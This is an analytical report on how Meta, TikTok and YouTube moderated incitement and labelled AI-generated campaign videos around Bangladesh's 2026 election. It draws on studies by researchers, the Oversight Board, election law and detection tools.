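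Meta removed Hossain's page on the afternoon of the 19th, more than 12 hours after the attacks on the newspapers. Eight public groups with about a million members between them had published 88 posts inciting or justifying the violence, and Meta removed none of these in real time. The problem went beyond speed, because many of the posts in the analysis were still online in late January. Meta had either never reviewed them or had decided to leave them up.

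The Bangladesh Telecommunication Regulatory Commission (BTRC) told The Daily Star that it had reported 165 items to platforms over 18 and 19 December. On the evening of the 19th it sent Meta an urgent letter. Hasan, in *Govt urges Meta to act against violence-inciting content amid unrest*, quotes its complaint that Meta's delays were "creating an opportunity for further incitement". The regulator said that Meta had no office in Bangladesh and had not given timely answers to urgent requests sent through formal channels. It asked Meta for stronger Bengali moderation and closer monitoring until the election. According to The Financial Express' *Govt urges Meta to curb violence-inciting content*, the National Cyber Security Agency sent a similar letter listing posts, many of which officials had already reported.

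Both sets of critics had an interest in blaming Meta. The Daily Star was a victim of the attacks, and the government had failed to stop them. Police stood by, and the interim leader's press secretary apologised publicly because the help he had called for did not arrive in time. The regulator's letter went out about 20 hours after the first attack, by which time Meta had removed Hossain's page. Still, the posts of 15 December and those that remained online in January support the complaint whatever the critics' motives. The posts the analysis quotes did not depend on AI, but Meta would need the same knowledge of Bengali to judge a synthetic video.

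Earlier that year, Meta had begun to rely more on user reports. Meta (2026) explains in its human rights report for 2025 that it focused its automated systems on illegal and high-severity content, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, and waited for user reports before acting on less severe violations. It also required much higher confidence before its systems took a post down. These changes should reduce wrongful removals, but they leave more of the work to people who report posts, who depend on Meta to respond.

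The EU observers called the platforms' response to the 2026 election insufficient. Meta had over 73 million users in Bangladesh but entered the campaign without a dedicated election centre. It answered official takedown orders and worked with three fact-checking organisations. Google offered no Bangladesh-specific support and had no partnership with the country's fact-checkers. This falls well short of the close cooperation the government had described after its talks with Meta, although the two could have been in contact without a formal agreement.

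Quicker action would not always be better. Global Voices' *Meta removes Bangladeshi community archivists’ pages through false copyright claims* (2026) describes how The Red July, a Bangladeshi archiving group, lost its two main Facebook pages, one with about 300,000 followers. An administrator said the pages had received eight to ten copyright strikes at once and Meta suspended them almost immediately, leaving no time to respond. Copyright complaints go through a different process from reports of incitement, but if Meta acts on either without checking them well, people can use false ones to silence others.

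### What the platforms did do

Platforms have acted against covert political networks in Bangladesh. In May 2024 Meta announced that it had removed 50 Facebook accounts and 98 pages, which it linked to people associated with the Awami League and its research wing, the Centre for Research and Information. Some pages posed as news outlets, and a few used the BNP's name while attacking the party, according to The Daily Star's *Meta removes 50 FB accounts, 98 pages linked to AL, CRI* (2024). TikTok shut down a covert operation that year whose accounts used invented personas to amplify messages favouring a party it did not name.

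The Awami League was still in power when Meta made its accusation, so the company was at least willing to embarrass a government that could make trouble for it. But the removals are weak evidence about its Bengali moderation. Meta explains in its *Q1 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2024) that in such cases it looks at behaviour, not content. An investigator can often spot fake accounts that work together without judging whether each post is true. The announcement also came almost five months after the election, and Global Voices found some of the accounts still running on X under the same names.

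Meta has given few details of its election work in Bangladesh. Its representatives met the Election Commission in August 2023, and a commission official said afterwards that Meta had committed to removing posts for violations such as hate speech. Chowdhury (2023) reported in *Bangladesh polls body asks Facebook’s parent to remove ‘disinformation’ in election run-up* that a Meta spokesperson, asked about the meeting, referred to a "consistent approach to protecting election integrity" and regular contact with governments and civic groups. The president of a journalists' union worried that the commission might flag posts merely because they hurt a party it favoured. Meta therefore has a good reason not to grant every official request, even if it should answer them quickly.

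On its general elections page, Meta cites more than $30 billion spent on safety and security over a decade and over 200 covert networks removed worldwide since 2017, but doesn't say how much of this work involved Bangladesh. The summary of crises in its human rights report for 2025 lists Kashmir, Indonesia, Madagascar, Serbia and unnamed "other countries" as places where it applied its crisis protocol.

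TikTok seems to have done more for the 2026 vote. The EU observers found that it was the only platform with a formal agreement with the Election Commission, and it ran an election information centre in its app. They still reported that partisan influencers and fake media accounts spread disinformation on both TikTok and Facebook.

Shoeb Abdullah, co-founder of the digital rights group Activate Rights, told Dihingia in *Bangladesh’s Post-Uprising Battle Against Disinformation* that Facebook used to have channels through which local researchers and campaigners could raise concerns. Before the 2026 election, he said, it held some discussions with international organisations but did not meaningfully engage with local ones. Meta reports that it consulted a wide range of rights groups in 2025 and that its "Trusted Partners" flagged content in more than 20 countries and regions. Both accounts could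 be accurate if few of those partners were Bangladeshi. Abdullah also said that local groups had lost funding and withdrawn from this work, so Meta may not be the only reason for the loss of contact.

There may also have been less disinformation for platforms to miss than many people feared. Aman found that AI-generated disinformation was not widespread in the January 2024 election. Sumon Rahman of FactWatch told BOOM that few people had invested in deepfakes because the contest lost momentum after the opposition's boycott. That explains the small number without crediting platforms, and no BNP boycott limited demand in the 2026 election.

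Yet Abdullah thought organised disinformation in 2026 was less extensive than expected. His group's monitoring did not find much "dangerous speech", the term researchers use for speech that could lead to violence. The EU observers were more alarmed, counting 23 incidents in which divisive content reached around a million views within 24 hours. Dawn's *Bangladesh election* (2026) cites The Daily Star's count of 220 cases of disinformation from party-aligned actors in a month. Abdullah was comparing the campaign with what people had feared, whereas the observers deliberately monitored groups they considered high-risk. But the observers also reported that the attacks on minorities that many had feared during the election did not happen, and Abdullah said misleading claims did not appear to have had widespread real-world consequences. Slow moderation may therefore have done less damage in February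 2026 than in December 2025.

### What platforms disclose

On 10 February 2026, two days before the vote, Amnesty asked Meta how it would stop Facebook from endangering human rights in Bangladesh. It also asked how Meta assessed risks to minorities and whether it had identified content from abroad that affected Bangladeshi users. Meta replied that it could not answer within the two weeks Amnesty had allowed. That deadline fell after the election, so missing it is weak evidence about Meta's preparations. Amnesty had also requested data on reports of content targeting minorities, Meta's response to those reports and its staffing for Bangla moderation. These figures would help much more to settle the dispute, but Amnesty mentioned no answer in its March statement.

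Platforms can publish figures for a single country. Dhaka Tribune's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 community guidelines enforcement report* (2026) reports that TikTok removed 15.4 million videos in Bangladesh in three months. TikTok found 99.9% of them before users reported them, and removed 98.4% of those within 24 hours of posting. These rates are high, but they cover only videos TikTok removed, not harmful ones it missed. They also cover every kind of violation, and worldwide only 1.6% of removals were for misinformation.

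Platforms also report government requests. Bangladesh's government asked Google to remove 5,827 pieces of content in 2024, according to Prothom Alo's *Transparency report*. Such figures help expose censorship, but they don't measure how long an ordinary user waits for an answer.

It is hard to prove that Meta underinvests in Bengali without better data. The regulator reported 165 items but has not published when it reported each one or what happened to it. If Meta removed 150 of them within two hours, the complaint about delays would look unfair, but if it removed only 15 after two days, the complaint would be damning. Studies by outsiders are also biased, because they can only collect posts that are still online when they search. They miss whatever Meta removed quickly, which makes its record look worse than it is.

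Even good evidence of delay would not show that Meta has too few Bengali reviewers, because the delay could also come from its decision to act only when it is very confident, or from poor routing of urgent reports. To identify the cause, researchers would need the number of Bengali reviewers, how many reports they handle, how long they take and how often they are wrong, along with the same figures for other languages. Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury, who runs Digitally Right, told the Financial Times that the attention a platform gives a country depends on the country's importance as a market. Sabhanaz Rashid Diya, a former Meta executive who founded the Tech Global Institute, a think tank, said that platforms were not taking AI misinformation as seriously outside the West. Her experience makes her view worth more than most outsiders', but researchers would still need those figures.

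The EU observers recommended that Bangladesh legally require platforms to report regularly on their moderation. The country's 2025 cybersecurity ordinance requires the government to publish information about content it has had blocked or removed, but the observers found that the government published nothing about its takedown requests during the campaign. The regulator could release the times of its 165 reports without waiting for Meta, and researchers could then at least check which of those posts are still online.

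## Whether AI labels are applied and what they can achieve

The Business Standard's late 2025 article on AI and the election based its case for labels on the fake video of a Rapid Action Battalion officer. The clip carried a popular news outlet's logo, the officer moved naturally, and a brief fade-out was the only visible clue that AI had made it. Because viewers can't always tell by looking, the reporter called for a law requiring labels, so that people would know how to react to a synthetic video.

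In Dhaka Tribune's 2025 article *AI-generated videos stir political storm ahead of Bangladesh elections*, Shishir called on the government or the Election Commission, rather than the platforms, to set legal rules before the vote. He said the rules could allow "positive" campaign videos made with AI if they carried a disclaimer, but should ban negative videos, attacks on rivals and hate speech. He added that digital literacy in Bangladesh was only around 10%.

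The disclaimer is easy to defend, but the ban is not, because attacking a rival's record is a normal part of an election. Taken literally, Shishir's rule would outlaw a truthful attack in an AI-generated voice but permit an empty promise with a disclaimer. It also fits poorly with his criticism of the Digital Security Act, which officials had used against dissent. The quotation is short, so he may have meant only false or abusive attacks. Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury of Digitally Right was more cautious, telling Bubun and Ayon (2026), in *Onslaught of AI content aims to sway voters*, that blanket bans could hurt candidates with less money.

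### How a post gets an AI label

A post can get an AI label if the uploader discloses the use of AI, the platform reads provenance metadata in the file, or software detects that the content is synthetic.

Meta, YouTube and TikTok require uploaders to disclose realistic AI video, but compliance depends on the uploader's honesty. People who want to deceive have an obvious reason to ignore the rule, and others may not bother to follow it. A Facebook page called "Jamaat Shibir Supporters" readily told Dismislab that it had made its campaign clips with Veo 3, Google's video generator. *GenAI Storms Bangladesh's Pre-Election Campaigns* (Toma, 2025) reported that none of the Facebook videos in that study carried a label.

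In theory, provenance metadata works without the uploader's cooperation. Under the C2PA standard, an AI tool writes a record into the file it produces, and a platform can read the record and add a label. But some tools write no record, and users can easily remove one before posting. A screen recording, for instance, creates a new file without the record. Toma found that party supporters in Bangladesh downloaded and reposted one another's videos, and the record could be lost each time a video was copied.

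According to the Oversight Board's March 2026 decision, *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, Meta can automatically apply its ordinary "AI info" label only to still images. Video and audio get the label only if the uploader discloses the use of AI. The Board also cited a study in which only some of the images and videos made with Meta's own AI tools carried the metadata and were properly labelled.

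Detection software looks for signs of AI in the picture or sound itself. It can work on a file without metadata, but it gives only a probability, and it can flag real content as AI or miss content that AI made. TikTok uses such software alongside disclosure. The Board told Meta to invest in better detection and to put invisible watermarks in whatever its AI tools create. These watermarks are signals hidden in the content, and they are usually harder to remove than metadata.

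Some viewers never see a label that a platform has applied. Abrar and Islam found in *Unlabeled AI-generated media floods election campaigns as platforms fail to enforce rules* that Meta's label appeared in the main Facebook app but not on the website or in Facebook Lite, a version for cheaper phones and slow connections. Mozilla and AI Forensics had found a similar gap in TikTok Lite. People with basic phones may well be among those who most need the labels.

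### What researchers counted in Bangladesh

Dismislab counted labels on campaign videos twice, about six months apart. The Daily Star separately studied AI content on Facebook but did not report how much of it lacked a label.

| Study | Period | Platform | AI items | Without a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toma | 18–28 June 2025 | Facebook | 70 | 100% |
| Toma | 2025 | TikTok | 26 | 35% |
| Abrar and Islam | 1–15 January 2026 | Facebook | 576 | 60% |
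| Abrar and Islam | 1–15 January 2026 | YouTube | 181 | 94% |
| Abrar and Islam | 1–15 January 2026 | TikTok | 50 | 100% |
| Bubun and Ayon | 14 December 2025–14 January 2026 | Facebook | 97 | Not reported |

Toma collected every AI campaign video that appeared on her public Facebook feeds and removed duplicates. The remaining 70 videos had more than 23 million views in total. Most showed invented voters, including Hindu women and rickshaw pullers, endorsing Jamaat or another party. She looked for signs of Veo to identify AI, such as clips of exactly eight seconds, stitched sequences and slightly mechanical speech. Facebook chose what she saw, so the sample probably favours popular videos.

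She found the TikTok videos by searching for parties and their symbols. Seventeen of the 26 had a notice, which she thought TikTok's systems had probably added. But the warning that the information "may return results that are not relevant" sounds more like a notice for a search feature, so fewer than 17 videos may have had a clear AI label.

In January, Abrar and Islam collected everything posted over 15 days by 21 Facebook pages and profiles that regularly shared AI videos. They then checked seven linked YouTube channels and two linked TikTok accounts. Their total of just over 800 videos counts some more than once, because the same clip often appeared on several platforms. They describe this sampling clearly but don't fully explain how they decided that a video was AI-made, though for two examples they point to a cut every eight seconds.

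Facebook's unlabelled share fell from 100% to 60% between the two studies, but this does not show that Meta's enforcement improved, because Toma recorded what reached one person and the later study followed known producers. Since Meta could not label video automatically, most of the labels in January probably came from uploaders who disclosed their use of AI. That would also explain why a single page could have both labelled and unlabelled AI videos. The January result for TikTok is even weaker evidence because it comes from two accounts.

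Bubun and Ayon monitored 615 pages, profiles and groups that they thought might spread disinformation or hate speech, and 19 of these shared the 97 AI items. They judged each item by eye, then ran it through DeepFake-O-Meter, a free detection tool from the University at Buffalo. It gave 91 items a probability of 88% to 99% of being AI-made and four others 73% to 79%. One image scored only 31%, although the reviewers were confident it was AI-made. The weekly count rose from nine to 33 during the study. The items drew 1.6 million reactions, comments and shares within a day of posting.

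All three samples came from places where the researchers expected or happened to see AI content, so we can't use them to estimate what share of all political posts in Bangladesh used AI. They do show that all three platforms left obvious, repeated failures to label uncorrected, including on pages that posted AI videos almost daily.

### The Oversight Board's criticism and Meta's response

Čejková (2026) reports in *Meta’s Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation* that in July 2024 Meta moved its rules on manipulated media from the list of misinformation it removes to the list of content it labels. She objects that this leaves users to verify content themselves, though their attention and media literacy vary. Her objection is especially strong in Bangladesh if Shishir's figure for digital literacy is even roughly right.

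There is also a good argument for the change. The Oversight Board holds that misleading people is not in itself a legitimate reason to restrict speech, and a label is less intrusive than removal. Meta says it still removes misinformation that is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or interfere with political processes. A deepfake of a candidate withdrawing from an election, like those of January 2024, might therefore still qualify for removal.

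The Board's March 2026 decision concerned an AI-generated video of ruined buildings in Haifa, which a Facebook page posing as a news source posted during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. The video drew more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, and Meta's software queued it for fact-checkers the same day, but nobody reviewed it. When the Board took up the case, Meta said too much time had passed for a label to be relevant.

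The Board decided that the video should have had a "High Risk AI" label. Meta reserves this label for AI content that creates a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter. Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply it, after a human review that rarely happens. The label does not reduce a post's reach, though people who try to reshare the post may see a warning. Some Board members wanted Meta to demote such posts as well. The full Board concluded that a system so dependent on disclosure and special review could not keep up with AI-generated content.

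The Board made seven recommendations, and Meta replied on 8 May. Meta declined to write separate rules for AI content and said its existing crisis procedures already covered another recommendation. It described three more as partly implemented, including those on detection and provenance metadata. It was still assessing whether it could use high-risk labels more often and publish its penalties for failing to disclose AI. Mansour, who co-chairs the Board and so was defending its work, worried in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* that some earlier recommendations had stayed under assessment for more than two years.

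Another case showed that Meta sometimes chooses not to label a deepfake it has examined. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a video of a Scottish councillor appearing to excuse rape by refugees. Meta decided not to label it because it seemed intended as comedy, according to Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026). The Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove the video as hate speech, according to the Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026). A majority of the Board thought that if the video had stayed up, it should have carried the high-risk label, while one minority preferred the ordinary label and another would have removed it as misinformation.

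The Board called Meta's deepfake rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" when it announced that decision and a similar one in September (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). It wanted stronger penalties for accounts that repeatedly share harmful deepfakes, and data on when Meta applies its labels. Such data would be useful in Bangladesh, where outsiders have had to count the labels themselves.

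On 2 December 2026 Meta introduced a penalty for realistic AI content that lacks a required label. The company now limits the reach of such content and stops recommending accounts that repeatedly break the rule. This penalty could matter more than any change to the label itself. Dupré's *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that uploaders can regain their reach by disclosing the use of AI or asking for a review. EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026) adds that the duty to label now covers realistic still images and that the change took effect immediately.

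This gives page owners a reason to disclose. An administrator of one of the pages in Dismislab's January study reported wanting an Islamic party in power, but also acknowledged that the pages earned money. Losing recommendations would presumably reduce such a page's audience and income. But Meta can penalise only what it detects, and in March it could not automatically label video. Unless its detection has improved since then, the new rule will miss much of the kind of content Dismislab found.

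### What a label could change

An AI label shows that a video was made with AI, but not whether its claims are true. The difference is small for videos of invented voters, because their main deception is that these people exist. Tropa Majumdar, who directs an advertising agency, told Toma that the videos' "entire premise is a lie" for this reason. A label that viewers notice and believe would expose that deception.

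Labels could also cover material that fact-checkers struggle to rate. Bubun and Ayon classed 50 of their 97 items as manipulation, meaning that the items relied on insinuation and offered no checkable evidence. For example, a platform can label an invented fruit seller as synthetic even though a fact-checker can't easily rate his fear of extortion "False".

A label helps much less when an AI character makes a factual claim. One video in Toma's sample alleged that the BNP had murdered more than 150 people, a claim for which Dismislab found no credible evidence. A viewer could learn from a label that the speaker was synthetic and still believe the number. The label can even protect such a video, because fact-checkers then can't rate it "Altered" and have to disprove the claim itself.

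None of the Bangladeshi studies tested whether labels change what people believe or share. They relied on comments, many of which treated the characters as real. One user thanked an old man who endorsed the BNP in a video, calling him "uncle". Comments can show that some people were fooled, but not how many, and Bubun and Ayon suspected that bots had written some of them. A proper test would randomly assign voters to see the same video with or without a label, then compare their beliefs, voting intentions and willingness to share it. The study of user-written notes on X is a poor substitute because, unlike AI labels, those notes explain what is wrong with a post.

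The value of a label depends partly on how alert viewers are, and experts disagree about that. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, told Toma that friendly synthetic characters may be more dangerous than hostile deepfakes because people are less on guard. If so, a label could help a lot by making them wary. Sumon Rahman of the University of Liberal Arts Bangladesh told Abrar and Islam that during elections people readily believe and share whatever favours their side. Committed supporters might then ignore the label, though undecided voters might not.

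If platforms label only some fakes, people who get used to seeing labels may assume that a video without one is real. In Dismislab's January sample, 40% of the Facebook videos had labels, so that assumption would have been wrong for the other 60%. The risk is plausible, but the Bangladeshi counts did not measure it.

People also make the opposite error and dismiss real footage as AI. The Business Standard called this a dangerous trend in Bangladesh but gave no example. The Oversight Board observed it during the crises in Iran and Venezuela in 2026. Better labelling of fakes could make such denials less convincing. At present, a missing label is almost no evidence that a recording is real, so a politician can still dismiss a genuine one as AI. Provenance metadata from the camera might help show that the recording is real, if it survives the upload.

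### Election rules in Bangladesh and the EU

Bangladesh's rules on AI for the 2026 election banned deception but did not require labels. The code of conduct for parties and candidates prohibited using AI with "dishonest intent". It also prohibited false, misleading or defamatory content, AI-made or not, that was meant to mislead voters or damage someone's reputation. An Election Commission official told Abrar and Islam that "dishonest intent" mainly meant spreading false information, and that criticism without fabricated claims was acceptable. This approach is narrower than the ban on negative videos that Shishir proposed, and safer for political debate.

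A 2025 amendment to the election law made it a crime, under Article 73A, to knowingly make or share false or misleading content to harm a candidate or influence the result. The article applies from the formal notice of an election until the official publication of its result. Rahman (2025), in *How misinformation threatens next election*, gives the maximum penalty as six years in prison and a fine of 150,000 taka. The videos of June 2025 appeared too early to fall under the article.

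These rules fit the campaign poorly. According to Global Voices' *The social media battlefield*, candidates had to register their official social media accounts. But none of the 19 accounts in The Daily Star's study officially belonged to a party. The code covered parties, candidates and people acting for a candidate, so it is unclear whether it applied to supporters acting on their own. Article 73A does cover them, but prosecutors would have to prove knowledge and intent, and show that an invented voter's opinion was false or misleading. Jyotirmoy Barua, a Supreme Court lawyer, told Abrar and Islam that the law was unclear and that the commission should require disclaimers.

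A labelling duty avoids most of these questions, because it applies whether or not the content is false. Both The Business Standard and Dismislab held up the EU as an example before the AI Act's duty to disclose deepfakes was due to start in August 2026. Europe therefore has at most a few months' experience of the duty, which is too little to show that it works. India offered a more concrete model before Bihar's state election, when its election commission required parties to label synthetic material across at least 10% of the visible frame. A label of that size would be hard to miss even in Facebook Lite, because it is part of the video itself.

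### Shishir's training and the limits of detection tools

When neither platforms nor uploaders label synthetic media, journalists have to identify it themselves. Shishir demonstrated how to do this at a workshop in Dhaka on 27 December 2025, covering Google's reverse image search, the video verification tool InVID, and two AI detectors, Deepware and Hive Moderation, according to DigiBanglaTech's *AI and Accuracy* (2025). He stressed that it is important to use several methods.

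That is good advice, because the tools provide different kinds of evidence. A reverse image search can find the original of an altered or falsely captioned photograph. InVID can extract still frames from a video for a journalist to search. Neither will find an original if AI generated the whole scene, as in most of the campaign videos. A detector can assess such videos, but the image that scored 31% shows why a journalist should not rely on a single score. Even agreement between two detectors is weaker evidence than it seems if both perform poorly on videos from the same new generator.

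A journalist who trusts a detection tool's score may report a fake as real if the score is wrongly low, or help a politician dismiss genuine footage if it is wrongly high. Ordinary users are in a worse position. *Seeing Isn't Believing*, a survey of 73 people in Bangladesh, found low confidence in spotting manipulated content and a lack of effective detection tools. The sample is too small to describe the country, but it gives no reason to expect most voters to identify fakes themselves.

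Speed limits newsrooms more than accuracy does when they check AI videos. The 21 Facebook accounts in Dismislab's January study posted 576 AI videos in 15 days, or about 38 a day. A newsroom would have to find each video, test it and publish a correction, which most of the video's viewers might never see. The platform holds the original upload and can put a notice where people watch it.

AI detectors would also miss some misleading videos. At the same workshop, Shafiqul Alam, the interim leader's press secretary, complained about deepfakes and said someone had cut a 27-minute speech of his into a misleading one-minute clip. If the clip contained only his real words, an AI detector should not flag it, and a journalist would need the full recording to expose the edit.
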